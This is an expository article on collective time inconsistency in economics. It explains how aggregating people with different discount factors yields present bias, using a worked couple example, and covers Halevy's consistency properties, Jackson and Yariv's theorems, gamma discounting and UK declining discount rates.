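# Collective time inconsistency: combining the preferences of people who discount the future at different rates

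## Discounting, group choice and three meanings of consistency

Collective time inconsistency is the tendency of a group to choose a plan and later overturn it, even though no member's preferences have changed and nothing unexpected has happened. It arises when a group combines the preferences of people who discount the future differently, so that a delay reduces the value of a benefit more for some members than for others. This can happen even when every member would be consistent if choosing alone. Households, company boards, legislatures and villages that share a fishing ground all face the problem.

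*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates collective time inconsistency with a couple named Constantine and Patience. For each day that a benefit is delayed, Constantine multiplies its value by 0.5 and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. They share whatever the household gets, enjoy it equally, and decide by adding their two valuations. They can have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow. They also consider the same choice a day later, between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after.

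| Offer, judged today | Worth to Constantine | Worth to Patience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

The couple takes the 10 if it is available today, but waits for the 15 if both offers are a day further off. A day later, if they still add their valuations in the same way, the totals are again 20 for the 10 and 19.5 for the 15, so they take the 10 they had planned to pass up.

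Constantine wants the 10 and Patience wants the 15 in both cases. When the 10 is available at once, Constantine loses 2.5 by waiting for the 15 and Patience gains only 2. When both offers are a day further off, Constantine loses 1.25 and Patience gains 1.6. Patience's gain also exceeds Constantine's loss for every longer postponement, because the loss halves with each day and the gain shrinks by only a fifth.

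Reversals like this undermine plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money on one more indulgence. Similarly, a group can start an expensive project one year and cancel it halfway through the next year.

### Discount factors, felicity and weights

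Here 0.5 and 0.8 are discount factors. A discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit for each period it is delayed. Economists often quote a discount rate instead, which measures how fast value falls with delay. A rate $r$ corresponds to a factor of $1/(1+r)$, so Constantine's rate is 100% a day and Patience's is 25%. A more impatient person has a higher rate and a lower factor.

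Someone who applies the same factor to every period of delay discounts exponentially. If $c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots$ is what the person consumes in successive periods, the whole stream is worth

$$U = u(c_0) + \beta u(c_1) + \beta^2 u(c_2) + \dots$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $u$ is felicity, the value the person gets from consumption within one period, before any discounting. Felicity normally rises with consumption but ever more slowly, so a second helping adds less than the first. The 10 and the 15 in the couple's example are already amounts of felicity, not of money or food. Nothing in the reversal depends on how quickly either partner gets full.

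To choose for several people, a planner needs one ranking of plans. The planner may be a person, a committee or simply a rule of calculation, and the most common rule is a weighted sum:

$$W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

The group multiplies the utility of each member $i$ by a weight $w_i$. Constantine and Patience have equal weights. Only the ratio between the weights matters, since doubling both changes no ranking.

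Such a sum, with positive weights, satisfies unanimity, also called the Pareto condition, which means that the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do. Pakhnin's (2021) survey, *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, uses a slightly stronger version, under which the group must also prefer a plan that is better for one member and no worse for the rest. Jackson and Yariv regard unanimity as a minimal restriction on any way of combining preferences, and it restricts the couple only lightly. Patience will give up 10 today for anything above 12.5 tomorrow, because $12.5 \times 0.8 = 10$. Constantine needs more than 20. Under unanimity, the couple must therefore choose 10 today over 12 tomorrow, but wait for 25. Between 12.5 and 20 the partners disagree, so unanimity does not determine their choice.

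Within that disputed range, the equal-weight sum sets a threshold above which the couple waits for the later offer, and this threshold changes with the delay. With 10 on offer today, the couple waits for anything above about 15.4 tomorrow. With both offers a day further off, it waits for anything above about 14.6. An offer of 15 falls between the two thresholds, so the couple's choice reverses. An offer of 14 or 16 would have produced no reversal, which is why a group can have inconsistent preferences for a long time without noticing.

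Whether the members consume together or apart matters a good deal. The couple has common consumption, one stream of benefits that both partners share. Under private consumption, each member has a separate stream drawn from a common total. Pakhnin explains the difference with a village. If the villagers own a meadow, they can divide it into plots, and each can graze cattle according to their own patience. They cannot divide a fishing ground, because fish move about, so somebody has to set one rate of catch for everyone. Patient and impatient villagers would set different rates.

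People seem to differ greatly in patience. Pakhnin reports an analysis by Falk and colleagues of a 2012 survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which differences between people in the same country made up 86.5% of the individual variation in patience. Another survey, of about 7,000 students in 53 countries, produced annual discount rates from 14% in Australia to 1,567% in Bosnia and Herzegovina, though rates as high as Bosnia's are hard to accept as a measure of pure patience. Members of a household may also disagree because they have different life expectancies. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years than he can, so savings are worth more to her. The theory does not need large differences. The couple's problem would persist, over a narrower range of offers, even if their discount factors were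 0.79 and 0.80.

### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

The couple's story contains two comparisons, one between today's rankings of near and distant offers and the other between today's plan and tomorrow's decision. In everyday use, "inconsistency" can mean a mismatch in either, and much of the dispute over what groups can and cannot do comes from confusing the two.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguished three properties that a person or group may have. All three concern a series of rankings of the available plans, one for each date at which somebody might judge them.

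Preferences are time consistent if the ranking of plans at one date agrees with the ranking of what remains of those plans at later dates. The payment dates stay fixed, and only the date of judgment changes. A time-consistent couple that today prefers a payment of 15 on Wednesday to one of 10 on Tuesday will still prefer it on Tuesday.

A ranking of plans made at a single date is stationary if postponing any two plans equally does not change how they rank against each other. The date of evaluation stays fixed while the payment dates move, so stationarity can be checked without knowing how the plans will be ranked later.

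Time invariance means that a ranking of payments stays the same when the decision date and the payment dates shift by the same amount. A couple that on Monday chooses 10 immediately over 15 a day later therefore makes the same choice on every other day.

Halevy defines the properties for single dated payments. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, extend them to whole streams of consumption. Write $V_\tau(c)$ for the value, judged at date $\tau$, of a stream $c$ that begins at once, and write $(a, c)$ for the plan that delivers $a$ first and then $c$ one period later. In this notation, which leaves out the possible influence of past consumption, the definitions are:

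| Property | Condition, for all dates $\tau$, benefits $a$ and streams $c$, $c'$ |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | $V_\tau(a,c) \ge V_\tau(a,c')$ exactly when $V_{\tau+1}(c) \ge V_{\tau+1}(c')$ |
| Stationarity | $V_\tau(a,c) \ge V_\tau(a,c')$ exactly when $V_\tau(c) \ge V_\tau(c')$ |
| Time invariance | $V_\tau(c) \ge V_\tau(c')$ exactly when $V_{\tau+1}(c) \ge V_{\tau+1}(c')$ |

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. The proof is easy to see from the table, which contains only three inequalities, because each property makes a different pair of them equivalent. Suppose a ranking is stationary and time invariant. If the judge prefers $c$ to $c'$ when both are a period away, then by stationarity the judge also prefers $c$ when both start now, and by time invariance the judge will prefer $c$ when both start at the next date. The judge therefore keeps to the plan, so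 the ranking is time consistent. The other two cases are proved the same way, starting from a different pair of properties.

The couple's ranking is not stationary, because today they prefer the 15 if the offers are a day away and the 10 if they are not. Tomorrow, when the offers are close at hand, their ranking can match only one of today's two. They can take the 10, which breaks their plan but judges near offers as they do today, or keep the plan and wait for the 15, which means judging near offers differently. A group whose members have different discount factors cannot in general have all three properties unless it follows only one member's preferences.

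Jackson and Yariv use the phrase "time consistency" more broadly. In their example, a person who prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow should also prefer $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101. The person makes both judgments today, so by Halevy's definitions the example concerns stationarity. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's requirement amounts to stationarity and time invariance together, which is more than a person needs to keep to their plans.

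### Three ways to have one property and lack the others

Pakhnin shows that the properties really are separate by writing down three series of utility functions, each of which has one property and neither of the others. In the series that is only time consistent, the first date is special:

$$U_0 = u(c_0) + \alpha\beta u(c_1) + \alpha\beta^2 u(c_2) + \dots$$
$$U_1 = u(c_1) + \beta u(c_2) + \beta^2 u(c_3) + \dots$$

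and every later function looks like $U_1$. The extra factor $\alpha$ marks down everything after date 0. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both be 0.8. At date 0 this person takes 10 at once over 15 a period later (10 against 9.6) but would wait if both were a period further off (6.4 against 7.68), so the ranking is not stationary. At date 1 the person compares 10 with 12 and waits, exactly as planned. No plan ever breaks, because each later function is what remains of $U_0$ multiplied by a constant. Time invariance fails, since the extra discount applies at date 0 and never again.

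For a series that is only time invariant, Pakhnin keeps the same $U_0$ and lets the extra discount return at every date:

$$U_1 = u(c_1) + \alpha\beta u(c_2) + \alpha\beta^2 u(c_3) + \dots$$

With the same numbers, the person who planned at date 0 to wait for the 15 values it at only 9.6 at date 1, and so takes the 10 instead. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting. When $\alpha$ is below 1, it is a standard model of present bias, which means being more impatient about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later. The two series begin with the same function, so someone who knew all of this person's preferences at date 0 still could not tell whether the person would keep to the plan.

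A person satisfies stationarity alone if they discount exponentially at every date but with a different factor each time, say Patience's 0.8 at date 0, Constantine's 0.5 at date 1, and some other number at date 2. At date 0 the person would wait for the 15 whether the choice were near or far. At date 1 the person abandons that plan and takes the 10, even though the ranking at each date has no present bias.

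An exponential discounter whose factor never changes has all three properties. For such a person, putting $a$ in front of a stream gives

$$V(a, c) = u(a) + \beta V(c).$$

Adding the same $u(a)$ to two plans and multiplying what follows by the same positive $\beta$ cannot change which plan ranks higher, so the ranking is stationary. The function $V$ is the same at every date, so the ranking is also time invariant, and these two properties together imply time consistency. Economists could go for so long without distinguishing the three properties because the person they usually model always has all of them. Millner and Heal point out that no observation of that person's choices could show whether the person cares about consistency or invariance. If we add the functions of two such people, postponement multiplies one part of the sum by 0.5 and the other by 0.8. Because no single $\beta$ applies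 to the whole sum, postponing two plans can change their ranking, and the three properties no longer occur together.

Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency can also occur separately in actual individuals. Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia for the smallest sum they would accept a week late in place of $10 or $100. Each student answered for a payment due immediately and for one due in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered again for a payment due immediately. Comparing two answers at a time tests for each property. A student with stationary preferences gives the same figure for the immediate and the distant payment on the first day. A time-invariant student gives the same figure for an immediate payment on both days. A time-consistent student gives the same figure on the later day as they gave in advance for that day's payment.

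Halevy analysed the choices of 117 students, and of another 59 in a second version where students chose again after five weeks without having been told beforehand that they would. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their patience had shifted between the two dates, much as in Pakhnin's stationary series. Halevy mentions two possible causes, the risk that any future payment carries and an unforeseen need for cash. Since the students were choosing between sums of money a week apart, a temporary shortage of cash could easily look like a change in patience. But Halevy reports that a substantial gap between stationarity and consistency remains after allowing for both causes. A test that asks people on one day about near and distant rewards would have misclassified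 many of these students.

The philosopher Schwarz objects to Halevy's theorem for a different reason in *Time consistency and stationarity*. Imagine someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not on two days running. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want wine today. They know they will drink wine on day 9, so they do not want any on day 10. This violates stationarity, yet when day 10 arrives they will fully agree with the preferences they have today. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions tacitly assume separability, meaning that the value of a benefit at one time does not depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy denies imposing this restriction.

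The example is a good one, but it counts more against a casual reading of time invariance than against the theorem. Millner and Heal let each ranking depend on past consumption, but they note that a time-invariant ranking cannot, so the wine drinker is not time invariant by their definition. Time invariance is therefore a stronger condition than "tastes do not change", and a person can fail it for sensible reasons. The couple's case does not involve this complication, because Constantine and Patience value each day's benefit separately. Their joint ranking still changes with postponement.

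### Where the problem came from

The modern discussion starts with Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which considers a single consumer who divides a fixed stock of goods over time, chooses the plan that looks best today, and is free to reconsider later. Strotz asked when the consumer would stick to the plan if every expectation came true.

A discount can depend on the calendar date or on how far away that date is. In Strotz's example, the weight a person gives today to a glass of champagne on 26 September may depend on how far off that day is, or on its being the drinker's birthday. A weight tied to the calendar stays the same as the day approaches, so it gives no reason to revise a plan, whereas a weight tied to distance changes every day. Strotz considered the second case the important one, so he assumed time invariance in the discounting from the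 outset.

Under the best plan, one more unit of consumption must have the same discounted value at every remaining date, because otherwise the consumer could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. The division of goods between any two future dates therefore depends on the ratio of their discount weights. When the consumer reconsiders, both dates are closer by the same amount, and the old division remains best only if the ratio is unchanged. For this to hold for every pair of dates and every moment of reconsideration, the weight on a delay of $t$ must have the form $k^t$ for some constant $k$, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, a person who decides in 1956 how to split consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

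Five years later, *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that impatience follows from simple postulates about how someone ranks infinite programmes of consumption, at least for broad classes of programmes, without assuming discounting. The postulates include continuity, some sensitivity to what happens in a given period, the existence of a best and a worst programme, and a lack of interaction between periods. The contentious postulate is stationarity. In the example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, it requires someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow to also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

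In *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) repair Koopmans’ full characterization of exponential discounting. They point out that he never stated which programmes the ranking covered, and that his axioms unintentionally ruled out felicity without an upper limit. Their theorem has two substantive conditions. Preferences must be stationary, and trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what comes afterwards. Together with technical conditions, which among other things keep the very remote future from dominating, these hold exactly when the person ranks programmes by exponentially discounted felicity. The preferences then determine the discount factor uniquely.

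In outline, the conditions together allow a programme's value to be written as a sum with one term for each period. Stationarity means that the terms from the second period onward must rank programmes just as the terms from the first period onward do. Two sums that always produce the same ranking can differ only by a constant multiple and an added constant, so each period's term is a fixed multiple, the discount factor, of the one before.

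Strotz and Koopmans reached the same formula from different premises. Strotz required plans to remain optimal as time passes, but Koopmans did not. As Koopmans later wrote with Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson, in a passage Millner and Heal quote, "All postulates are concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides decisions in the present. Halevy observes, however, that most of the literature has assumed time invariance without saying so, and Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, adds that economists have often overlooked the difference between stationarity and time consistency.

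The question about groups came out of public investment. Feldstein's *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1964) starts from choices such as nuclear or conventional power, and electric or diesel railways, where one option costs more to build and the other costs more to run. The comparison depends on how the planner discounts later costs, but the members of the public who bear those costs discount at different rates. According to Jackson and Yariv, Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Feldstein a year later both noted the difficulty of deriving a discount rate that stays constant over time for a society whose members differ. The same difficulty arises with Constantine and Patience. Their equal-weight sum discounts at about 54% between today and tomorrow, and at about 46% between tomorrow and the day after.

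## Why an average of discount factors is biased toward the present

The couple's discount rate falls with delay because their sum averages what a distant benefit is worth to each of them, and this average does not shrink at a steady pace. Suppose that all members share one stream of consumption and have the same felicity, and that the planner gives each member $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$. The planner can then collect everything that belongs to the same date:

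$$W = \sum_i w_i \sum_t \beta_i^t\, u(c_t) = \sum_t D(t)\, u(c_t), \qquad D(t) = \sum_i w_i \beta_i^t$$

$D(t)$ is the group's discount function, the value today of a unit of felicity that arrives after $t$ periods. If the weights add up to one, it starts at 1. The group's ranking therefore looks much like one person's, with a single felicity function and one multiplier for each date. For an exponential discounter, each multiplier is a fixed fraction of the one before. Pakhnin points out that the group's multipliers lack this pattern unless one member has all the weight. With equal weights, Constantine and Patience get these figures:

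| Delay in days | Value of a unit, $D(t)$ | Factor for one more day | Patience's share of the value | Offer a day later that matches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 50% | 15.4 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.685 | 62% | 14.6 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.716 | 72% | 13.97 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.741 | 80% | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.797 | 99% | 12.5 |

The factor for one more day is always an average of 0.5 and 0.8. The weights stay fixed, but Constantine's part of the sum shrinks faster than Patience's, so Patience's share in that average grows and the factor rises toward 0.8.

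### The proof that every mixed group has the bias

Jackson and Yariv proved that the weighted sum is present-biased whenever all members have the same continuous, increasing felicity and at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. Their definition of present bias has two parts. If the group prefers a later benefit to an earlier one, it must still do so when both are postponed equally. And for any length of postponement, there must be some pair of benefits for which the group prefers the earlier one when it is available immediately but the later one when both are postponed.

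To see why the result holds, write $p_i(t) = w_i\beta_i^t / D(t)$ for member $i$'s share of the value at delay $t$. The factor for one more period is then the average of the members' factors, taken with these shares. A further period multiplies each share by that member's own factor, and rescales the shares so that they again add up to one. A little algebra gives the change in the group's factor:

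$$\frac{D(t+2)}{D(t+1)} - \frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)} = \frac{\text{variance of the } \beta_i}{\text{mean of the } \beta_i}$$

where the mean and variance use the shares at delay $t$. The variance is positive whenever two members with positive weight have different factors, so the group's factor always rises. For the couple at delay zero, the variance is 0.0225 and the mean is 0.65, which gives the increase of 0.035 from 0.65 to 0.685.

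The couple's threshold for waiting therefore keeps falling, as the last column of the table shows. An offer of 14 produces no reversal when both offers are delayed by one more day, but it does when they are delayed by two. Any offer between 12.5 and 15.4 produces a reversal if the delay is long enough.

Greater disagreement makes the bias stronger. A couple with factors of 0.4 and 0.9 would have the same first factor, 0.65, but the next would be 0.746 instead of 0.685. Pakhnin reports that Nocetti and colleagues found the planner's discount factor to be higher when the members are more patient or more varied. He also cites work by Anchugina and colleagues on members whose own impatience declines with delay. If the members' discount functions all belong to the same class of declining impatience, the impatience of the weighted sum declines even faster.

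The proposition depends on the assumption of common felicity. Suppose that, before discounting, Patience gets 10 units of felicity from a small treat today and 11 from a large one tomorrow, while Constantine gets 10 and 23. After discounting, Patience prefers the small treat, by 10 to 8.8, and Constantine prefers the large one, by 11.5 to 10. With equal weights, they wait for the large treat. If both treats are a day further off, Constantine's gain from waiting falls from 1.5 to 0.75, while Patience's loss falls only from 1.2 to 0.96, so they choose the small treat. The more patient partner still gains influence with delay, but here that makes the couple less willing to wait.

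The proposition also matters when economists estimate time preferences from data on many people. They often treat a population as one representative consumer. Jackson and Yariv warn that this amounts to averaging preferences, so the representative consumer can appear present-biased when nobody in the population is. Over two days, for example, the couple's average multiplier is 0.445, but an economist who squared their average factor would expect 0.4225.

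### From exponential members to a hyperbolic group

How fast the group's impatience declines depends on how its members' discount factors are distributed. Jackson and Yariv consider a very large group with factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal weight on every member. The sum becomes an integral:

$$D(t) = \int_0^1 \beta^t\, d\beta = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

A unit of felicity is worth a half after one period, a third after two and a tenth after nine. These values follow the hyperbolic discounting formula, which economists and psychologists often use to describe present-biased individuals. The discount factor from one period to the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and tends to 1, because for every member, the group contains others who are more patient. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person who balances several motives, each with its own discount factor, might discount hyperbolically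 for the same reason.

Another of their examples combines exponential discounters with impulsive people who care only about the present. The impulsive members get a fixed amount of felicity from any immediate consumption, however small. The group then behaves as if delaying all consumption beyond the present had a fixed cost, and discounts exponentially after that. If the impulsive members instead have the same felicity as everyone else, the sum has exactly the quasi-hyperbolic form of Pakhnin's time-invariant series. The numbers also match if a fifth of the members are impulsive and the rest have a discount factor of 0.8.

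### Why unanimity leads back to a weighted sum

A group that respects unanimity cannot avoid the bias by choosing its multipliers in some other way. Jackson and Yariv's converse result establishes this for separable rankings, in which the value of a plan is a sum of the members' common felicity at each date times a multiplier for that date. Such a ranking satisfies unanimity only if it is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The group must therefore either give positive weight only to members who share one discount factor or be present-biased.

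Once the couple has settled on multiplying tomorrow's felicity by 0.65, as before, unanimity fixes the multiplier for every later day. Consider a change to any plan that adds 4 units of felicity today, removes 13 tomorrow and adds 10 the day after. It is worth $4 - 6.5 + 2.5 = 0$ to Constantine and $4 - 10.4 + 6.4 = 0$ to Patience. If the couple multiplied the felicity of the day after tomorrow by 0.43 instead of 0.445, together they would value the change at $4 - 8.45 + 4.3 = -0.15$. With another 0.1 added today, both partners would favor the change, but the couple would still reject it. With a multiplier above 0.445, the couple would accept some changes that both partners dislike.

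The general proof uses the same idea. The sequences $1, \beta_i, \beta_i^2, \dots$ of members with different factors are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others. If the group's own sequence is not a combination of the members' sequences, some set of gains and losses at different dates makes every member better off but lowers the group's total. A combination that gives a member a negative weight also fails, because a change that benefits that member greatly and everyone else slightly would lower the total. Jackson and Yariv assume that felicity has an unlimited range, so that gains and losses can be any size.

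A discount function can therefore be present-biased and still be unacceptable to a particular group. Constantine and Patience, for instance, could not adopt the quasi-hyperbolic function, because its discount factor stays constant after the first day and no mixture of 0.5 and 0.8 has that property.

### What counts as equal weight

So far the couple's equal weights have applied to utilities scaled so that a unit of immediate felicity counts as 1 for each partner. This scaling is a choice, and it favours Patience in one respect. A permanent benefit of one unit a day is worth $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 2 to Constantine and 5 to Patience, so under equal weights Patience's valuation counts two and a half times as much as Constantine's.

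Economists often remove this difference by multiplying each person's utility by $1-\beta$, so that a permanent benefit of one unit a day is worth 1 to everybody. Equal weights on these normalized utilities are equivalent to weights of 5/7 for Constantine and 2/7 for Patience on the original ones. The couple's discount factor then starts at 0.586, rises to 0.617 and 0.652, and still tends to 0.8. They still prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, but they now switch to the 15 only when both offers are three days further off.

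Normalization changes the evenly spread group's discount function from $1/(1+t)$ to $2/((1+t)(2+t))$, again scaled to start at 1. The new function falls much faster, and it gives any constant positive stream of felicity a finite value, whereas the old one gave it an infinite value. The original version treats members equally when a benefit comes today, and the normalized version treats them equally when a benefit lasts forever, so neither is the one correct meaning of equality. Jackson and Yariv's proposition holds for both versions because it allows any positive weights.

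### Gamma discounting and the difference between tastes and opinions

The best-known use of this algebra in public policy averages economists' opinions about the right discount rate, rather than people's tastes. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what real interest rate governments should use for projects to mitigate climate change. Their answers ranged from -3% to 27%, and he showed that a wide spread of views about the right constant rate makes the effective social rate decline over time.

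At an annual rate $r$, compounded continuously, a benefit due in $t$ years keeps a fraction $e^{-rt}$ of its value. Weitzman averaged these fractions rather than the rates. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, illustrate the effect of this averaging with two experts. If the experts recommend 3% and 5%, the average fraction corresponds to a constant rate of 4.0% over one year, 3.6% over a century and 3.2% over 400 years. If they recommend 1% and 7%, the rate over one year is also 4.0%, but it falls to 1.7% over a century and 1.2% over 400 years.

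The method's name comes from the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, which closely fitted the survey's answers. Averaging over a gamma distribution with parameters $p$ and $q$ gives a simple formula:

$$D(t) = \left(\frac{q}{q+t}\right)^{p}$$

Freeman and Groom fitted the positive answers with $p = 2.54$ and $q = 63.08$. The resulting rate is 4.00% over one year, 3.29% over 30 years, 2.41% over a century and 1.27% over 400 years. With $p = q = 1$, the formula becomes $1/(1+t)$. Discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 correspond to rates with this gamma distribution, so Jackson and Yariv's hyperbolic group is a special case of Weitzman's formula.

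The two averages have different justifications, even though their algebra is identical. Constantine's 0.5 describes how much a later benefit matters to Constantine, whereas an economist's 5% is advice about how a government should value money due in the future. That advice may partly reflect impatience and partly a forecast, for example that people will be richer and need the money less. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) nevertheless interprets gamma discounting as a way of weighting preferences, in which people with high rates have almost no interest in the distant future and so lose influence over it. That describes Constantine fairly, but an economist who recommends 7% may care a great deal about whether the government wastes money on distant projects, and the average gives that opinion little weight.

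Freeman and Groom argue that the right way to combine the answers depends on what the economists meant by them. If the answers express ethical views about future generations, asking more people measures the disagreement better but does not reduce it. Weitzman's schedule is then defensible but contentious, since majority voting, for example, might select the median rate, which need not decline. If the answers are forecasts of future interest rates, each additional expert adds information and the errors partly cancel, so the planner should be much less uncertain than the spread of answers suggests. Even if all the economists together knew only as much as 12 independent forecasters, the rate over 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. Freeman and Groom calculate that Weitzman's method makes the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon three times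 as high as in this forecasting case.

Weitzman's question did not separate the two meanings. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 experts about the components of a risk-free rate, including pure time preference and the effect of growing wealth. The experts disagreed about procedures and exact values, but more than three-quarters found the median rate of 2% acceptable, a kind of agreement that an average of everyone's preferred rate cannot show.

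### Why governments use declining rates

The British government justifies its declining discount rates by uncertainty about the future values of the rate's components, and its guidance does not appeal to differences in people's patience. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Only 0.5 percentage points of the initial 3.5% represent impatience. Another 1 point is for catastrophic and systemic risks, and 2 points reflect the expectation that people will grow richer and so gain less from additional consumption.

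Each of these rates applies only to the years in its band, whereas Weitzman's figures are averages over the whole delay. Over a century, the Treasury's schedule averages about 3%, above Weitzman's 2.41%. For projects that last more than 50 years, the Treasury also requires a second calculation that leaves out pure time preference, because of ethical concerns about transferring wealth from future people to present ones.

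The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, also relies on uncertainty. It recommended discount rates of 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125, but these are not Treasury policy. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. A strong decline is justified only if growth might settle into a persistently different pattern, and many of the people they surveyed expected slower growth in the long run.

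Britain introduced declining rates in 2003, and the review says that many other governments followed. In their 2014 paper, Freeman and Groom listed France, Norway and Denmark among the countries that recommended declining rates.

A schedule based on uncertainty can still produce reversals like the couple's. A project that would cost £100 million 40 years from now and return £103.2 million a year later passes at today's rate of 3.0% for those years. If officials restart the same schedule in 40 years, they will use 3.5% and reject it. Pakhnin reports Newell and Pizer's argument that "time inconsistency" is a misleading name for this when the future is uncertain, since nobody knows today that the plan will be dropped. If officials reject the project because growth was faster than expected, they are responding to new information, whereas Constantine and Patience have learned nothing new when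 they take the 10.

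## Why a consistent and unanimous group must follow one member

Constantine and Patience could try to avoid reversals by multiplying their valuations instead of adding them. Today's 10 then scores 10 × 10 = 100 and tomorrow's 15 scores 7.5 × 12 = 90, so they take the 10. If both offers are a day further off, the scores are 40 and 36, and they still take the 10. Each day of delay multiplies every score by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so postponing both offers equally never changes the choice. The rule also satisfies unanimity, since a plan that both partners value more has a higher product.

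The rule stops being consistent when the couple has something else to enjoy in the meantime. Suppose they will get 20 today whatever they choose, and are planning whether to take 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Including the 20, the first plan is worth 25 to Constantine and 28 to Patience, a product of 700. The second is worth 23.75 and 29.6, a product of 703, so they plan to wait. By tomorrow the 20 will be gone, the products will again be 100 and 90, and they will take the 10.

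Jackson and Yariv raise the possibility that the couple might instead judge each plan by the partner who values it less. If felicity is never negative and the valuations are on their original scale, no plan is worth more to Constantine than to Patience, so Constantine decides everything. Patience's valuations can matter if both partners' valuations are normalized so that a permanent benefit of one unit a day is worth 1 to each, but then the reversals return. Today's 10 is worth 5 to Constantine and 2 to Patience, and tomorrow's 15 is worth 3.75 and 2.4. The lower figures are 2 for the 10 and 2.4 for the 15, so the couple waits. If both offers are delayed by two days, the lower figures are 1.25 for the 10 and 0.94 for the 15, so the couple plans to take the 10. This is the opposite of present bias, because the couple is more patient about near offers than about distant ones.

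### What Jackson and Yariv proved

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that no more sophisticated rule would have worked. In their setting, any number of members share one stream of consumption. Each member discounts exponentially, but their discount factors and felicities may differ. The group ranks streams by a utility function $V$, which may combine the members' preferences in any way, as long as it is smooth. Smoothness means, roughly, that a very small change in consumption has a proportional effect on $V$. $V$ must also satisfy unanimity and a condition that Jackson and Yariv call time consistency.

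Their condition combines stationarity with independence. The product rule is not stationary, because the couple's ranking of the later offers depends on whether they have 20 today. Independence means that the ranking of two streams does not depend on consumption in periods where the two are identical. Stationarity already implies this for streams that begin the same way, because the group can apply it repeatedly to remove the common beginning. Independence also covers common consumption in the middle or at the end.

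A group that meets all these conditions must discount exponentially, with the same discount factor as one of its members. If members with the same discount factor also have the same felicity, the group must rank every stream as that member does. The couple can follow Constantine or Patience, but no compromise between them meets the conditions.

### A bargain over three dates

The proof begins with Koopmans' theorem, which implies that the group must discount exponentially, with a single discount factor $d$ and a single felicity $u$. It then uses unanimity to determine which $d$ and $u$ are possible.

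Unanimity rules out any discount factor outside the members' range. If the couple used 0.9, they would wait for 12 tomorrow rather than take 10 today, although 12 tomorrow is worth only 6 today to Constantine and 9.6 to Patience. If they used 0.4, they would take 10 today over 22 tomorrow, although both partners would rather wait.

A factor between 0.5 and 0.8 is harder to exclude, because whenever the couple compares just two dates, such a factor agrees with at least one of the partners. Jackson and Yariv therefore use three. Change felicity by $d^2 - k$ today, by $-2d$ tomorrow and by $+1$ the day after, where $k$ is a small positive number. A member with discount factor $x$ values the change at

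$$d^2 - k - 2dx + x^2 = (x-d)^2 - k.$$

The square is positive for every member whose factor differs from $d$. If $k$ is smaller than all of these squares, every member wants the change. The group's factor is $d$, so the group values the change at $-k$ and rejects it.

Suppose the couple settles on the average, 0.65. Both partners' factors are 0.15 away from it, so $k$ can be anything below 0.0225. With $k = 0.01$, the figures are:

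| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in felicity | +0.4125 | −1.3 | +1 | |
| Worth to Constantine (0.5) | 0.4125 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Worth to Patience (0.8) | 0.4125 | −1.04 | 0.64 | 0.0125 |
| Worth to the group (0.65) | 0.4125 | −0.845 | 0.4225 | −0.01 |

The algebra corresponds to a bargain between Patience and Constantine. The couple "invests" when it gives up 0.65 units one day to get 1 unit the next. A group with a discount factor of 0.65 is indifferent between investing and not investing on any day. If the couple invests today, Patience gains 0.15 and Constantine loses 0.15. If it invests tomorrow, Patience gains 0.12 but Constantine loses only 0.075, because Constantine discounts the delay more heavily. Constantine therefore cares more about today's decision, relative to tomorrow's, than Patience does.

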